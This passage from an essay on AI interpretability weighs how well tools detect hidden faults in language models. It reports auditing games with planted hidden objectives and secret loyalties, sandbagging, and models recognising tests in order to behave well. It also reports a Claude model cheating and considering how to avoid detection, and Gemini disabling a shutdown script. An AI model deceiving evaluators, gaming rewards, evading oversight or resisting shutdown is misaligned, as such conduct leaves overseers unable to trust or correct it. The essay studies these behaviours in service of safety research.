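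Batson's latest known statement is the abstract of his talk on 31 August 2026 at the *Foundations of Interpretability* workshop at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. He writes that his team has found a great many "biological" or even "psychological" phenomena in models and has mapped some of them to specific mathematical structures, but that "we lack a strong theory" of how the data, the model and the training process produce them. He hopes to move from "artisanal analysis" towards a science, but sets no date.

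Researchers can find faults without such a theory, just as people chewed willow bark for headaches before anyone knew about aspirin (an example Batson used with Frazier). But it is harder for them to claim they have found most of the faults, because they have little to guide their search beyond the ones they already know about. A theory of what training produces could suggest which faults to expect and where to look.

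IPAM's overview of the workshop warns that human bias can distort researchers' sense of how well their methods work, and that even an untrained model can yield visually compelling explanations. Batson's 40% figure is open to this bias because it depends on people judging that they have learned something non-trivial from a graph. Researchers guard against the bias when they carry out interventions.

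### A microscope and an MRI

Batson usually describes his work as biology. He calls the team's tool a microscope on *What's Your Problem?* and in the Lawfare episode, and Fast Company calls it an "AI microscope". *Decoding AI Minds*, a set of notes on a video that Anthropic released in August 2025, quotes him saying that the team does "biology on organisms we've made out of math".

The comparison to biology fits the circuit experiments well, because a biologist also chooses a specimen, looks at it closely, changes something and watches what happens. Amodei's MRI is a check-up for a patient whose illness nobody has identified. Studying well-chosen specimens can't show how often such a check-up would miss something.

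Batson's statements don't suggest that he is less ambitious than Amodei. Early in the Stanford lecture, he showed an AI-generated picture with too many fingers in it. Developers corrected this without learning why the extra fingers had appeared. Batson was concerned that language models' faults might likewise disappear from ordinary use but persist at the edge of the models' abilities, where people can no longer check the answers and already rely on them. Amodei's MRI is meant to find hidden faults of this kind.

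Batson and Amodei are not the only ones to use these metaphors. Kahn compared the circuit method to fMRI scans, and according to Video Highlight's *Artificial Intelligence in 2025*, a machine-written summary of the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the Anthropic team likened its own research to brain scans. Batson used his microscope metaphor for experiments he was already running, while Amodei was describing a tool that he expected to need another five to ten years.

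Batson and Amodei differ more clearly in what they were willing to predict. Batson had reason to sound hopeful, since he worked for Anthropic and often gave interviews about his own team's new papers. But he forecast only "some traction" and "much better accountings", and never estimated what share of faults researchers would find. If Anthropic's tools detect only a third of its models' problems in 2027, the company will have missed its goal, but Batson's forecasts could all still have come true.

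## How well interpretability finds problems in models

The most direct way to test detection is to give a model a fault and ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it. An Anthropic team did this in March 2025, as Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Amodei mentioned this test alongside the circuit results when he explained his optimism.

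### A fault planted on purpose

Many developers train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models have biases, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden aim of exploiting such biases. They first trained it on documents describing dozens of supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others too. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing.

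Four human teams investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a copy of the faulty model that anyone can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

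It is hard to tell how much of this success was due to interpretability, because no team had the training data without also having access to the model's internals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools had helped auditors in this game by letting them trace the model's odd behaviour to the training data behind it. A real fault may not be traceable this way, because the relevant data could be extremely rare or no particular data might be responsible. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, whereas an auditor of a commercial model doesn't know this in advance.

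Estimating a detection rate requires more than one fault in one model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked directly. Researchers give an AI agent different tools to audit the models, so they can compare the tools on the same faults.

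Some faults are hard to tell from ordinary weakness. In December 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI published an auditing game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Neither prompting the models nor simple readings of their internals consistently separated the sandbaggers from models that were performing as well as they could. According to the summary in FAR.AI's *All Publications*, further training reliably restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it also improved some models that had not been sandbagging, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that they had.

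### Natural language autoencoders

Reading feature lists and attribution graphs takes training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026), which Batson co-wrote, introduced a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language.

The tool consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, takes a list of the studied model's internal activity and writes a description of it. The second, the activation reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original list:

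$$h \;\xrightarrow{\text{verbaliser}}\; \text{description} \;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\; \hat{h}$$

Here $h$ is the original activity and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model they are studying, collect its activity, and train the pair by reinforcement learning to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$. The descriptions are useless at first but become more informative as the reconstructions improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this in three Claude models.

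This training does not directly reward the verbaliser for accurate descriptions. A false detail does not lower the score if it helps the reconstructor produce the right numbers. In one example from Anthropic, the description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model had read. People can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but this does not catch a fluent, false account of what a model was planning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

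*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) proposes a tool that is easier to check. It writes example texts that should produce a given pattern of activity, rather than describing the pattern. Researchers can then feed those texts to the studied model and measure whether they produce it. The examples activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder features held out for testing. The tool also identified the concepts behind steering patterns about as well as natural language autoencoders did. Someone still has to work out what the examples have in common, so the interpretation can go wrong at that stage instead.

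#### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The most important finding was evidence that the model recognised it was being tested. This could make the audit less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed a pattern of activity associated with this awareness, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%.

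Interpretability had therefore exposed a problem that ordinary testing missed. The 8% figure is uncertain, though, because suppressing several other patterns also stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it resort to blackmail. The intervention could have had side effects, so we can't treat 8% as the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use.

Researchers can use natural language autoencoders to look for a model's awareness that it is being tested, without altering the model. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but descriptions of its internal activity included statements such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

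Anthropic also looked at a test that gave Claude opportunities to take destructive actions while coding. The descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems that measures ability, and below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

The low figure for real conversations is reassuring, because a verbaliser that was simply prone to writing about tests would have done so there too. But nobody has an independent record of what Claude "suspected", so the error rate of the 16% and 26% figures is unknown. They are good evidence that Claude's answers alone understate its awareness of being tested, but weaker evidence of the size of the gap.

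In Anthropic's other examples, as with the jailbreak that Batson described, the tools helped explain problems that people had already noticed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection.

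#### How often the tool succeeded

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on the model with the planted chocolate habit. This time an AI agent played the auditor, and it won if it identified the single motive behind all the odd behaviour. The agent won 12% to 15% of the time when it had natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data that implanted the fault. Without the autoencoders, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

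The improvement is at least fourfold, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts to find a fault that was known to be there. An auditor could try repeatedly, and if ten attempts were independent and each had a 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 80%. But attempts with the same tool on the same model are unlikely to be independent, and the auditor would also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic calls the game a "toy model" of misalignment and treats the results cautiously.

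Running the tool on every token of a long transcript is also impractical, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. Auditors have to choose which parts to examine, and they can miss faults elsewhere.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on uses like these. Lindsey explained the shift on the team's behalf on 3 December 2026, so the explanation is only weak evidence of Batson's personal view.

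One reason Lindsey gives is that models write out less of their reasoning. Developers often look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will need monitors that read internal activity directly.

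Another reason is the growing need to investigate real incidents. The team has put significant effort into recent cybersecurity cases, including one that occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, partly to explain the causes to the public.

The shift brings the team's work closer to the 2027 goal in one respect, since detecting a fault doesn't require a full explanation of the model. But Lindsey expects the medium-term work to affect safety in 6 to 18 months, between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of that effect could come after the goal's deadline.

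The team also wants to catch misaligned behaviour during training. That would be useful, but if developers adjust the training whenever a monitor raises an alarm, interpretability will no longer be the independent test set that Amodei proposed.

Anthropic has since given itself more time to examine its models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

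The interpretability goal in Amodei's essay names no benchmark or rival method, but Anthropic has elsewhere set a goal that people can check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build by 1 January 2027 an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026 after comparing its system with recent bounties. Critics could dispute whether that comparison was fair, but they would know what standard the method had to meet.

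### The dispute over ambition

In May 2025, soon after Amodei published his essay, Neel Nanda challenged an argument he had once accepted. The argument was that a deceptive model can easily fake its answers but would struggle to fake its internal workings, so interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team but was writing in a personal capacity.

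Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, replies that interpretability has equally deep problems. Superposition and the errors of current tools make firm conclusions difficult even when a model is not deceptive. Showing that a model has no mechanism for deception is harder, because researchers who find none may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% or even 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule one out.

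Nanda originally wrote his post to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, but corrected it because Amodei had not explicitly claimed that. Nanda's standard is much stricter than the 2027 goal. He suggests "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is mainly concerned with superintelligence. A tool that consistently found 60% of the faults in today's models would meet a plausible reading of Anthropic's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on the "MRI for AI" than to the 2027 goal.

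Some readers thought he was asking for too much. One suggested that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations covered more like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts they addressed. A third proposed the easier task of finding out whether deception was rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. This wouldn't require proving that deception was absent, but it would work only if the tools detected roughly the same share of deception in each generation.

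Nanda argued for using interpretability alongside other imperfect methods, since it may catch some things they miss. He also said he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

#### Google DeepMind's change of direction

By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and turned to problems with measurable results, such as extracting a goal that someone has hidden in a model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues base much of their case for the change on their own work with sparse autoencoders during much of 2024. They had made the autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, but did not know what the added accuracy would let them do.

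The team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but in practical tests this was largely false. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a steering pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked better than the other methods, including sparse autoencoders. The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. Such discovery matters a great deal for the 2027 goal, because most methods that beat sparse autoencoders need researchers to specify first what they are looking for.

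The team also found that it could sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script, researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. This is a good reason to try simple methods first, but this method depends on informative written reasoning, which Lindsey expects to become scarcer.

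#### The case that networks are easier to read

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about ambitious work. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the theory that led many of them to replace neurons with learned features. Cammarata helped find the original example in 2019, when he and Olah saw a car feature in an image model that appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing the car there.

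Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image model in which researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. He used an improved architecture but kept the size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. They estimate that roughly 90% of these units have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

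He explains that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things got that way by gradually expanding what they detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects were unrelated.

The percentages depend on how strong a neuron's response must be to count, and on what researchers regard as one job. Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis and his language-model audits preliminary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely, but it comes from the same company and Cammarata is one of its authors.

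In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide more independent support. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, a neuron can still have unrelated uses at different times. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. To make a model get a fact wrong, they also usually had to change many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

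If Cammarata is right, Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders may reflect a flaw in those substitutes rather than in the larger ambition. Nanda's team can answer that it judges ambitious methods by what they achieve on practical tasks, and by that measure the early results for neurons are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge, appeared only to hide it. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

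### Faults that nobody planted

Trained classifiers work well for faults that developers can already name. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* described probes that detect reward hacking, or cheating to earn a reward, from a model's internal activity and are efficient enough to run while the model works. But a probe for cheating won't detect a secret loyalty unless the two share a signal, and somebody has to think of secret loyalties before building a probe for them.

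When researchers plant faults in a model, they know the total, so they can calculate what share an auditor finds. That share applies to real faults only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. Nanda, Engels and colleagues worry that artificially altered models have odd quirks that don't carry over to real systems, which could make the planted faults too easy to find. Planted faults could also be harder to find than real ones, because researchers train these models not to disclose them.

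Two audit teams could estimate how many faults a model has the way ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch. If one team found 20 faults and the other found 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. Together the teams would have found 25, or about 83% of that total.

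That estimate assumes the teams search independently and every fault is equally easy to catch. Audit teams tend to use similar tools and look for similar kinds of misbehaviour, so they would probably find many of the same faults and underestimate the total. If neither team's tools could detect a kind of fault, the estimate would leave it out altogether.
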